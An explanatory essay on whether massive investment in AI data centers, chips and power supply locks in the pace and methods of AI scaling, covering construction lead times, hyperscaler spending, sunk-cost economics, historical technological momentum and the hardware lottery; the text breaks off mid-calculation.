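# Data-Center and Power Investment as a Force Behind AI Scaling

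## The build-out and what it could lock in

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialised computer chips, on which companies train AI models and run them for users. Technology companies are building these data centers rapidly, mostly in the United States. The build-out, which includes the chips and power supply as well as the construction, is among the largest infrastructure investments in history. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and buildings, and signed contracts for far more, may find it too costly to pause or slow the development of more capable models, or to train models in some other way. It is also possible that the money already spent will limit their choices very little.

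### Why AI needs so much computing

Modern AI models are neural networks, large webs of numerical connections. Developers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting the connections when it makes mistakes, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first and most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, as weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular tasks, partly by rewarding good answers. Running the finished model is called inference, and each use takes additional computing.

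The scaling paradigm is the practice of improving AI mainly by using more computing power, both to train models and to run them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five every year since 2010. At fivefold a year, the requirement grows 125-fold in three years. Better chips cover part of the increase, and more chips have to cover the rest. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks computing for AI, describes how developers' needs have grown. Developers once rented small amounts of computing, but by the 2020s they had to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. To go further, companies must build new data centers and expand the factories that make the chips.

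Bengio and colleagues report that for most of the past decade, gains in AI came largely from bigger training runs. More recently, they have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, as "reasoning" systems do when they write out intermediate steps. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, sees the same shift in electricity use. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary on the agency's 2026 report, inference (running trained models) now uses more energy than training. So the data centers under construction are largely for running models.

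Bengio and colleagues describe the investment as a bet that computing power will stay important, and they think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue as before or speed up. The size of the investment is good evidence of what the companies expect, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

### The parts of a data center and the wait for each

One of these projects, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its cost at $32 billion, its construction time at around two years and its electricity demand at about a gigawatt, enough for the population of Seattle. Developers choose land mainly for the power they can get there. Distance from users matters little, because a signal crosses the United States in a small fraction of the time a model takes to compute its answer.

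Inside, the chips sit in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Network cables join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Packing the chips closely lets them exchange data quickly, but it also produces more heat than fans can remove, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and chillers outside the building release that heat into the air.

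Data centers get electricity from the public grid, through a substation whose transformers lower the voltage, or from an on-site power plant. The Abilene site is starting with its own gas turbines and will add a grid connection to expand. Most sites also keep diesel generators for outages.

Developers can build a data center faster than they can get power for it. In a survey of data center construction by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, which drew on 280 experts, 48% of respondents named access to power as the main constraint, according to Digital Watch's *Turner & Townsend report finds power access threatens AI data centre construction*. A Mitsubishi Power executive describes a similar squeeze in gas turbines, putting yearly demand above 100 gigawatts, three times its pre-pandemic level, in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).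 The best figures on construction come from Epoch AI, which tracks sites through satellite images and permits. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives the range of those figures.

| Part | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to seven years in the United States | Digital Watch |
| Gas turbines for an on-site plant | About five years | S&P Global |
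| Transformers | Two to three years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Building and cooling, from first construction to operation | Just over one year to about 3.6 years | GlobeSt |
| Racks, network and interior, after the roof is on | About 150 days | Epoch AI |
| High-end memory for the chips | One to two years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

The two longest waits are probably at the upper end of the range. According to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026), a sales executive at Siemens Energy, another turbine maker, said in April 2026 that the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031. S&P Global reported that by June a colleague was describing it as booked out only until fiscal 2028, with places for 2029 and 2030 going quickly. Sellers of scarce equipment also have a reason to urge early orders. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) examined planned sites location by location and concluded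 that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the capacity companies plan to build by 2030. Delays on that scale are a serious problem, but they would leave most of the planned capacity on schedule.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so the biggest developers evidently find ways around the queue. They build where power is available or supply their own, which is expensive. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA calculates that a site with its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to be reliable. It also doubts that this route is faster for the industry as a whole while turbines are in short supply. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, to last at least until the end of 2027. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf,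 2026) identifies another bottleneck in chip production, advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit.

These waits matter for lock-in because they force early decisions. A company that wants a new turbine running in 2031 may have to order it in 2026, long before it knows how it will be training models. But turbines and transformers are also the parts easiest to use for something else. Companies install the chips, which have few uses outside AI, near the end of construction.

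### How much the companies are spending

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers and rent out part of them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. Together, these four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That quarter's spending also equaled 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

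The four companies have told investors to expect combined spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, up from a little over $640 billion in January's guidance. Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is slightly below July's because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion when suppliers of outside capacity delivered late. That cut seems to reflect a shortage of supply rather than a decision to invest less. All four have signalled further increases for 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely unless the industry seriously slows its own pace.

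Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest went to its shops and warehouses. Alphabet gives the most useful breakdown, with about 65% of its technical spending going to servers and network equipment and 35% to data centers, which the company expects to last longer.

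TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts capital spending for a wider group that adds Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. In October, it forecast that the nine companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). TrendForce has raised its 2026 forecast since May, when *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put it at $830 billion.

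Higher prices explain part of the rise. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, mainly because of memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 2027 share is hard to believe because it would put memory spending at more than $900 billion, while TrendForce's own October figures imply that worldwide revenue from all servers, including their memory, will be about $1.1 trillion in 2027. Still, it is clear enough that a dollar of capital spending buys fewer machines than it did.

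Each machine does more, however. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. So in a year, spending doubles, the number of AI servers rises by about a third, and computing power more than doubles. The distinction matters for lock-in because companies stand to lose the money they spend, while developers work with the available computing power.

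The largest sites now exceed a large power station in power capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site of Amazon and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the largest in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, was second with about 946. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the two sites is uncertain because Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. It still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

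Planned data centers are not always built. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after work had begun there. The plans also depend increasingly on outside financing. Fitzgerald calculates that the four hyperscalers had $62 billion of free cash flow left after investment in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year before. The IEA considers the investment needed too large for company balance sheets alone, so it expects the speed of construction to depend on conditions in the capital markets.

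### Sunk costs, avoidable costs and lock-in

Four terms from economics do most of the work in this debate.

A *sunk cost* is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered. The wages of the crews who poured the foundations at Abilene are a sunk cost, whether or not anyone trains another model there.

An *avoidable cost* stops if the activity stops. An operator that switches off its racks no longer has to buy electricity for them, unless its supply contract sets a minimum payment.

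*Lock-in* means that leaving an established path costs more than staying on it, even if another path would have been better. An operator with a liquid-cooled hall may keep buying very dense racks because a refit would cost more than it saved, even though a simpler design would have been cheaper from the start.

A *stranded asset* is one that loses most of its value before the end of its planned life. For example, a data center's chips are stranded if the owner expected to use them for six years but, by the third year, customers will pay barely enough to cover the electricity.

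Epoch AI has modelled the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center belonging to a US hyperscaler, and the result shows how lopsided these costs are. The total is about $8.5 billion a year. Most of it is the purchase price of the equipment, spread over its life with a return for investors: each dollar spent on servers counts as 24 cents a year, each dollar spent on the building as 13. The electricity follows from the model's inputs. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts. Cooling and other overheads raise that by a factor of 1.14, and the site runs at 71% of capacity on average through the 8,760 hours of the year, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

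1,000,000 × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

Electricity is about 7% of the total. That share changes with the assumed life of the chips but stays below a tenth, whether they last three years and the model's total rises to about $13 billion, or seven years and it falls to $7 billion. Staff and maintenance add some avoidable costs. An owner can also recover part of the remainder by selling used chips, in which case only the loss on the sale is sunk.

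The owner of a finished data center therefore gains by keeping it running as long as customers pay more than the avoidable cost, even if the owner never earns back what it spent. A company that has yet to order a data center has to expect customers to pay the full $8.5 billion a year before building makes sense. Sunk costs are thus a strong reason to keep using existing data centers, but not a reason to build more. Companies that have signed obligations to pay for things not yet delivered fall between these two cases, and their incentives depend on the terms of the contract.

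A company that fears its chips will become stranded assets has a motive to defend the development path that made them valuable, but it loses that motive once the chips have lost their value.

### Pace, training approach and heavy use of computing

People who speak of AI as "locked in" may mean any of three things. The investment could lock in the *pace of development*, or how quickly models become more capable. It could lock in the *training approach*, which at present means pre-training one large network on a vast body of data and refining it afterwards. Or it could lock in *heavy use of computing* for any purpose, including running old models for paying customers. People often use evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

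Investment in data centers and power does seem to push the pace of AI development, though the evidence is partial. Meta told investors in October that Muse, its family of models, is very expensive to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would let the business turn a profit as revenue grows (quoted in Fitzgerald). A company in that position needs quick technical progress for its investment to pay off, but the progress Meta describes is in cost more than in capability. Meta's statement also doesn't show that the current training approach is safe from replacement, since Meta would presumably welcome any method that delivered the saving, including one that made half its present techniques obsolete. Nor does it show that heavy computing will persist. A tenfold gain in efficiency could mean a tenth of the computing for each task, and total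 use would then grow only if people gave the models more than ten times as much work.

The size of the new sites is a better guide to the training approach. Developers could spread a training run over several distant data centers, but they would first have to solve some awkward networking problems. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that within two years the largest training run would need computing equal to about 2.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, or some 25 times as much as xAI used for Grok 4. It also estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site would have twice as much computing as that run would need. With so much capacity in one place, developers have little need to work out distributed training, so the build-out favours centralised training. But the size of a site doesn't determine whether a company starts its next training run this year or in five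 years. It also isn't evidence that the build-out favours heavy use of computing, because the same chips in five smaller sites would use about as much.

Heavy use of computing can continue without frontier development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although it expects that this could change within a few years, as OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the rest. If those laboratories stopped training new models, a large part of the world's AI chips would still have the same work to do. Even a data center owned by one developer does not depend on that developer's own plans. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, arranged for a competitor, Anthropic, to use its Colossus 2 site from June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the site will cost about $58 billion when complete. The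 owner of such an expensive data center wants it full, and a tenant that only runs existing models can fill it as well as one that trains new ones.

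## The case that the investment carries scaling forward

A large technical system can keep developing in the same direction even if nobody decides again that the direction is right. The American historian Thomas P. Hughes called this *technological momentum*. He studied systems such as electricity networks, in which machines, engineers, managers and financiers depend on one another, and argued that these systems become harder to redirect as they grow. The Society Pages, a sociology website, attributes this resistance to both material and psychological commitments, because people invest money in factories and build careers around them. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, adds that an organization's early technical choices shape its culture, so that its members stop exploring alternatives.

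In the case of AI, the argument is that companies own data centers that are cheap to keep running and owe money for the next ones, which they can pay only if their business grows. Their suppliers and staff have specialized in the current way of working, and their researchers prefer ideas that run well on the chips they have. No single pressure has to be overwhelming, because together they could make it much easier to keep scaling than to stop or try something else, even if the original reasons for scaling had weakened.

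### From ammonia to gasoline

Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. Shortly before the First World War, BASF began making ammonia, an ingredient of fertilizers and explosives, by combining nitrogen with hydrogen. Fritz Haber invented the method, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process. It needs high temperatures, enormous pressure and a catalyst. BASF had to learn to make hydrogen cheaply, build vessels strong enough to hold it and find good catalysts. Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, traces the chemical groundwork of Germany's synthetic fuel industry to this effort.

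During the war BASF built a second, very large ammonia plant at Leuna. When the war ended, it had a staff of chemists and engineers who specialized in high-pressure hydrogen, and they looked for other things to make with it. They first made methanol, by combining hydrogen with carbon monoxide, and within six months they were producing it on an industrial scale at Leuna. Next they turned to making gasoline from coal. Friedrich Bergius, a chemist outside the company, had already turned coal into oil using hydrogen under pressure, but his gasoline could not compete with natural petroleum without further refining, according to *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984). BASF took up the process at Leuna in 1925–26, as it was merging with other firms to form IG Farben. It had a new catalyst that the sulfur in coal did not poison, and it decided to build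 an experimental plant to produce 100,000 tonnes a year.

The chemistry worked, but *The Magnifying Glass*, an essay published by the Berlin arts center HKW, describes the costs as horrendous and the plan as close to failure. In 1933, the year the Nazis took power, IG Farben signed the Gasoline Agreement with the government, hoping for guaranteed sales. Hughes argued that momentum helped lead the company to sign. It had put so much money and skill into the process that it badly needed a customer, and the regime wanted fuel it did not have to import.

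In this story, high-pressure hydrogenation survived while its products changed. The closest equivalent in AI is heavy use of computing. If today's models disappointed their buyers, companies with idle chips and expert staff would look for other work that needed both, and might not care much whether it used the present training approach.

The case has weaknesses as evidence. *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch* (1987), a study of two IG Farben executives, praises Hughes's article as path-breaking but treats it as superseded by a later book by the historian Peter Hayes. The study also cites evidence that the company had not recovered its costs by 1945. So momentum did not make coal gasoline a good investment, and the company might well have given up without a government that wanted the fuel for its own reasons.

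Hughes himself did not think momentum was irresistible. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with American Heritage, he rejected the idea of technology as a juggernaut that drags society behind it. His history of electrification, *Networks of Power*, describes how nervous small-town councils in Victorian England delayed electric power for years. But electric power was then a young system, and Hughes thought young systems were easier to steer. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends his account beyond the momentum stage to describe how mature systems change, meet opposition and eventually shrink.

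### AI as infrastructure

*Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Robbins and van Wynsberghe, 2022) applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that it is becoming infrastructure itself and is no longer just a tool for improving infrastructure such as roads or power grids. People rely on AI in maps, social networks and fraud checks, and notice it mainly when it breaks. When Facebook, which runs on AI, went down in 2021, many businesses in Ghana could not operate. New infrastructure also has to fit what already exists, as the early internet did by running over telephone lines, so each layer limits the next.

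Robbins and van Wynsberghe see a danger that society could become tied to everything AI needs, including sensors, data networks and computing centers, in the way it can become tied to a coal-fired power plant. A coal plant is expensive to build but cheap to operate, and once it is running, its owners, workers and customers all have reasons to keep it. The need for AI infrastructure also continues after a model is trained. Many models failed during the COVID-19 pandemic because people's behavior had changed, and developers had to train replacements.

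They wrote before ChatGPT's release, and their concern is the environment. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how hard it would be to stop using AI. It also concerns users more than developers. A hospital that depends on an AI system needs someone to keep running and updating it, which would lock in some use of computing, but the hospital doesn't need the next model to be ten times larger. The comparison with coal works best for the buildings and power supply, since a coal plant can run for decades but AI chips last only a few years.

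*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment from the German Informatics Society, comes closer to addressing the scaling paradigm. It distinguishes path dependence, in which past decisions make some future choices more expensive, from lock-in, in which past decisions effectively rule out alternatives. This definition of lock-in is stricter than the usual economic one.

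The assessment describes two ways AI becomes entrenched. First, data centers and supply chains are long-lived and expensive, so they are slow and costly to change. Second, when one approach dominates, such as large networks trained on vast amounts of data with specialized chips, it shapes industry standards, university courses and research priorities. Practitioners and policymakers then come to favor methods that need a lot of computing. Schön and colleagues also argue that competition leads companies to use efficiency gains to build larger models and enter new markets. Meta, for example, found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite big improvements in efficiency, because cheaper computing encouraged new uses.

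The assessment is fairly weak evidence of actual lock-in. It is a narrative review of other people's work, with six interviews about farming, oil and gas, and waste management that it presents only as illustrations. Much of its discussion of infrastructure also relies on Robbins and van Wynsberghe, so the two publications aren't independent support. The AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* makes a different claim, that pursuing scale was a choice that locked in a few large firms' control of the market. Those firms could keep that control even if they changed how they trained their models.

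These accounts make the general idea plausible. The mechanisms protect different things, so judging how strong the effect is in AI requires looking at each one separately.

### Existing capacity is cheap to keep using

Suppose a company is thinking of building a data center for $40 billion. It wants to recover the money over five years with a 10% yearly return, and it expects the site to be worth nothing afterwards. The standard formula for equal yearly payments gives:

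$40 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $10.6 billion a year

Electricity, staff, maintenance and other avoidable costs add another $3 billion a year, so the company should build only if it expects annual revenue of at least about $13.6 billion. Once the site is built, the $40 billion is a sunk cost, and the company should keep running the site if it expects revenue of at least $3 billion a year.

| Yearly revenue | Build the site? | Keep running it once built? |
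|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $8 billion | No | Yes |
| $2 billion | No | No |

The middle row shows how a data center can be a bad investment and still stay open. With $8 billion of revenue, the owner has $5 billion left after avoidable costs. That is less than half of the $10.6 billion it had counted on, but closing would leave it with nothing. The data center could keep running even if the owner went bankrupt, because a buyer could pay up to about $19 billion for five years of that surplus and still earn the same 10% return.

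Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Maybe there is no AI bubble*, also expects the data centers to outlast any financial crash, but for a political reason. He thinks governments might rescue the industry because generative AI is well suited to surveillance. This is speculation, and the cost argument doesn't depend on it.

The same arithmetic does not justify building the next site. If revenue per site has fallen to $8 billion, the company should keep the old site and cancel the new one. Spare land or grid capacity at an existing site can make expansion cheaper, but only by the amount the company would otherwise have paid for it.

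This is a serious limitation, because scaling depends on new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of chips sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, which implies that roughly 60% of all AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past twelve months. If the trend continued for two more years, today's chips would provide only about a sixth of the total. If the industry kept all its existing data centers busy but built no more, scaling in the usual sense would stop.

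The owner faces the test for new investment again when the chips wear out or become obsolete. If $28 billion of the original $40 billion went on chips and other equipment with a five-year life, and $12 billion on a building and power supply that are still usable, replacing the equipment at the same price would cost about $7.4 billion a year. The owner would need $10.4 billion in annual revenue to cover that and the avoidable costs. The surviving building and power supply lower this threshold by about $3.2 billion compared with a new site, but an owner with $8 billion in revenue still would not buy the new chips.

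Owners may replace old chips even sooner where electricity is scarce. Suppose the site earns $8 billion with its present chips but could earn $20 billion with new ones on the same power supply. The old chips leave $5 billion after avoidable costs. The new ones would leave $9.6 billion after avoidable costs and the yearly $7.4 billion for equipment. The owner should therefore replace the old chips even though they still work. The owner would then be scaling because the new investment is more profitable, not because of the money already spent on the old chips.

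### Uncertainty, waiting and the sunk-cost fallacy

The simple rule assumes that a company knows its future revenue. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit modeled a firm that does not, because the price it can charge moves up and down at random. The firm pays a lump sum to enter the market, may have to pay another to leave, and must pay the entry cost again if it returns. Dixit found that the firm should enter only when the price is well above its full cost, including interest on the entry cost. Once in, it should leave only when the price has fallen well below its running cost, since conditions may improve. Between those two thresholds, the firm stays as it is, whether in or out of the market.

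An example shows why the entry threshold rises. Suppose the company expects its $40 billion site to bring in $14.5 billion a year on average, above the $13.6 billion it needs. Annual revenue is equally likely to be $23 billion or $6 billion, and the company will know which in a year. If it builds now, it gains $35.8 billion in present value in the good case and loses $28.6 billion in the bad one, for an average gain of $3.6 billion. If it waits and builds only in the good case, it avoids the loss. Its expected gain is then half of $35.8 billion, discounted by one year, or about $16.3 billion, which is more than four times the expected gain from building now.

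Uncertainty therefore gives companies more reason to keep existing data centers and less reason to build new ones, which counts against the idea that the investment carries itself forward. The best reply is that competition makes waiting risky. Waiting makes sense only if the opportunity will still be there in a year, and an AI company that holds back may lose customers to its rivals, along with its place in the queue for turbines and memory. If it would lose enough by waiting, the company should build before the uncertainty is resolved. In that case, though, competition is driving the construction rather than sunk costs.

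Dixit's other threshold also needs some adjustment for AI. The plant in his basic model lasts forever, so an owner who tolerates a few bad years still has a valuable asset when prices recover. AI chips lose value while their owner waits. An operator might accept revenue slightly below $3 billion for a few months to keep its staff and customers, but it would have much less reason to do so for years.

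None of this requires anyone to commit the *sunk-cost fallacy*, the mistake of continuing with something because of how much has already been spent on it. The owner who keeps the site open with $8 billion of revenue is reasoning correctly. If revenue had settled permanently at $2 billion, an owner who kept the racks on to avoid wasting the original $40 billion would lose another $1 billion a year for no benefit. Ordering a second site to vindicate the first would be a larger mistake of the same kind, and executives who have publicly defended heavy spending may well be tempted to make it. Outsiders would need to know an unprofitable data center's revenue and avoidable costs before concluding that its owner keeps it running because of this fallacy.

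### Fixed obligations require growing revenue

A company that has ordered computing for future years has to pay for it out of revenue it doesn't yet have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion on an annual basis at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so a company that expected this growth would have to commit well in advance to buying $1 trillion of computing a year.

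Amodei said that a company that did this and earned even $800 billion would go bankrupt, and that no hedge could prevent it. An error in the growth forecast could leave revenue well below that. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion.

Obligations like these give a company a strong motive to increase revenue, and better models are one of the main ways to do it. Amodei also explained that a developer can't just keep selling its current model, because rivals would overtake it and demand would disappear. He gave a hypothetical example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and earns $4 billion the following year, with $1 billion of inference costs. The model makes a $2 billion profit over its life, but the company loses $7 billion in the year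 it earns that revenue because it also spends $10 billion training the next model.

Investment can also drive scaling when demand forecasts are too optimistic. In another of Amodei's simplified examples, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for inference, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and half for training and research. If customers buy a third less than expected, revenue falls to $100 billion and inference needs only about $33 billion of computing. The company has already paid for the rest, so about $67 billion of computing is available for training and research instead of $50 billion. Amodei said the company would train stronger models but would not be profitable. A shortage of customers could therefore speed up capabilities research for a while, which is probably the most direct link between overbuilding and the pace of development.

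This cannot continue indefinitely. A company without profits eventually has trouble paying for computing, and Amodei expects diminishing returns from devoting a larger share of computing to training. He estimates that raising that share from 50% to 70% would allow a model only 1.4 times as large. He also expects the growth in training costs to level off, because computing cannot keep tripling every year when the economy grows far more slowly.

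Fear of bankruptcy also restrains the build-out. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei said he could not buy $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027, even though part of him wondered whether growth would continue. Anthropic would rather risk having too little computing to meet demand. Amodei described this approach as more careful than that of some competitors, who he thought had not worked out the risks they were taking. As a rival chief executive, he has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the obligations are most burdensome for the companies that planned least.

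Revenue can grow without a more capable model. A company can find new customers for its existing models or make them cheaper to run, as Meta says it intends to do with Muse. In Amodei's first example, a company that stopped training would save $10 billion and turn its $7 billion loss into a $3 billion profit. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, thought the profit would last about two months before customers left for better models. That objection depends on other companies continuing to train. If they all stopped together, each would still owe the same amount for computing, but none would need a new model to keep up with the others. The amount each owed would also depend on who signed the contracts and on what terms.

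Commercial pressure affects even companies with a reason to resist it. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it focused too little on safety, and that he now admits his own company struggles to balance safety with profits. His admission makes it more plausible that financial commitments influence decisions about the pace of scaling. It doesn't show how large that influence is, because a company with no data-center contracts would still want to beat its competitors.

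### Suppliers and staff specialize

The high-pressure chemists at Leuna are the model for this mechanism. People who have spent years learning to do something well tend to propose more of it, and their employers tend to listen. In AI, these specialists include the engineers who make thousands of chips work together and the firms that design racks, cooling systems and power plants for data centers.

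In *Steel, Servers and Power*, the investor Sequoia Capital expected the next models to need around 300,000 GPUs each, which would add 18 to 24 months of construction before training could start. It thought skill in construction might matter more than research breakthroughs. In a typical project, a property developer acquires land and power, signs a technology company to a lease of 15 or 20 years and borrows against the lease. Contractors then bring workers to the site for about two years. Everyone involved gains experience that makes the next large data center easier to build.

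Sequoia Capital describes the lenders in such a deal as relying on the tenant's credit rather than on future demand for AI. A lease from a company with strong credit can therefore finance a building even if the lender doubts that AI revenue will ever cover its cost. This helps the build-out proceed without agreement about its prospects. It also means that the tenant can still owe rent after several generations of chips have come and gone.

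Sequoia's forecast that construction would decide the race now looks too simple, because much recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer. Many suppliers also depend less on AI than they appear to. Turbine makers can sell to electric utilities, and electricians can work on hospitals or factories. The long waits for turbines and transformers suggest that manufacturers have not expanded as fast as AI companies would like, and those that haven't built extra factories don't need the boom to continue to pay for them. Suppliers whose products have few other buyers are more exposed, above all the makers of AI chips.

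Specialized staff can also apply their skills to something new. The German chemists moved from ammonia to methanol to gasoline within about a decade, and researchers who know how to train one kind of neural network can usually learn to train another. If they refuse, competitors may make the switch instead. *Momentum* gives the example of the American car industry, whose commitment to large vehicles seemed to have led it into a dead end. Toyota, which had taken a different path, stood to profit. So specialization can hold back individual firms for some time, but it keeps a whole industry on course only if all the firms specialize in the same thing.

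### Research favors ideas that suit the hardware

AI firms largely specialize in the same thing because they use similar chips. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, described how this affects research in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hardware once held back neural networks themselves. Researchers knew the essential method for training them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors of the time carried out instructions largely one after another. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications, so they are practical at scale only on machines that can do many at once. Rapid progress came after researchers adopted GPUs, which manufacturers had designed for video games. Companies responded to that success by designing chips specifically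 for neural networks, such as Google's TPUs, which made the networks even cheaper to use.

Any rival to the standard approach now has to run on machines that engineers have optimized for that approach. A method that needed half as many calculations but used GPUs a fifth as efficiently would take two and a half times as long to run. A researcher comparing the two would probably drop it, and chip designers would never hear of it. The more companies spend on chips of the present type, the greater the advantage of ideas that fit them. The habits and research priorities that Schön and colleagues describe would strengthen the effect, since students learn the methods that employers can use.

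This is the best argument that the investment locks in the training approach, though it applies to a broad family of methods rather than one specific method. Developers have already moved much of their effort from pre-training to post-training and reasoning without abandoning GPUs. Schön and colleagues also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models performed competitively with a fraction of the computing that comparable models used. They conclude that the preference for ever larger models reflects the industry's priorities more than technical necessity. But DeepSeek still trained large neural networks on GPUs, so its success is better evidence against the need for so much computing than against the influence of hardware.

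The advantage of the present chips also may not last, because their owners will need to replace most of them within several years. A method that had proved effective by then could attract money for its own chips. Designing those chips would take years, however, and until they were ready the inventors would have to show that the method worked on hardware built for something else.

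## The case that the investment leaves developers free to change course

The chips that give current training methods an advantage are also quite flexible. The same GPU can train a model, answer a customer's question, test a safety technique or try out a new idea. On one view, companies have therefore bought general computing capacity, which doesn't commit them to a particular pace or approach. Another view is that the investment can't lock developers in because a cheaper method or disappointing revenue would destroy much of the assets' value and investors would take their money elsewhere. Both views count against lock-in, but they make nearly opposite assumptions about how well the assets would hold their value if conditions changed.

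### Moving chips from one job to another

Operators assign work to GPUs through software, so moving chips from training to serving customers is mostly a matter of scheduling. Suppose a developer splits its computing evenly between capabilities research and serving customers. If it halved the computing used for research, it could serve 50% more customers, assuming there was enough demand, and would spend about the same on chips, rent and power.

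Developers seem to regard the division of their computing as adjustable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing, and the company expects that allocation to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes deliberately shifting computing toward customers and safety research.

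A developer could also sell surplus capacity to someone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference combined. The rest of the market could probably absorb one developer's surplus, though prices would fall if several developers sold at once. The seller would also lose some money on capacity built for giant training runs, because it has faster and more expensive network links than most inference needs.

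### How much computing one model needs

This argument is stronger if training a leading model uses only a small part of the available capacity, as recent figures from Anthropic suggest. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set limits for themselves based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its developer refines it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that set new performance records.

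An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds a day) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

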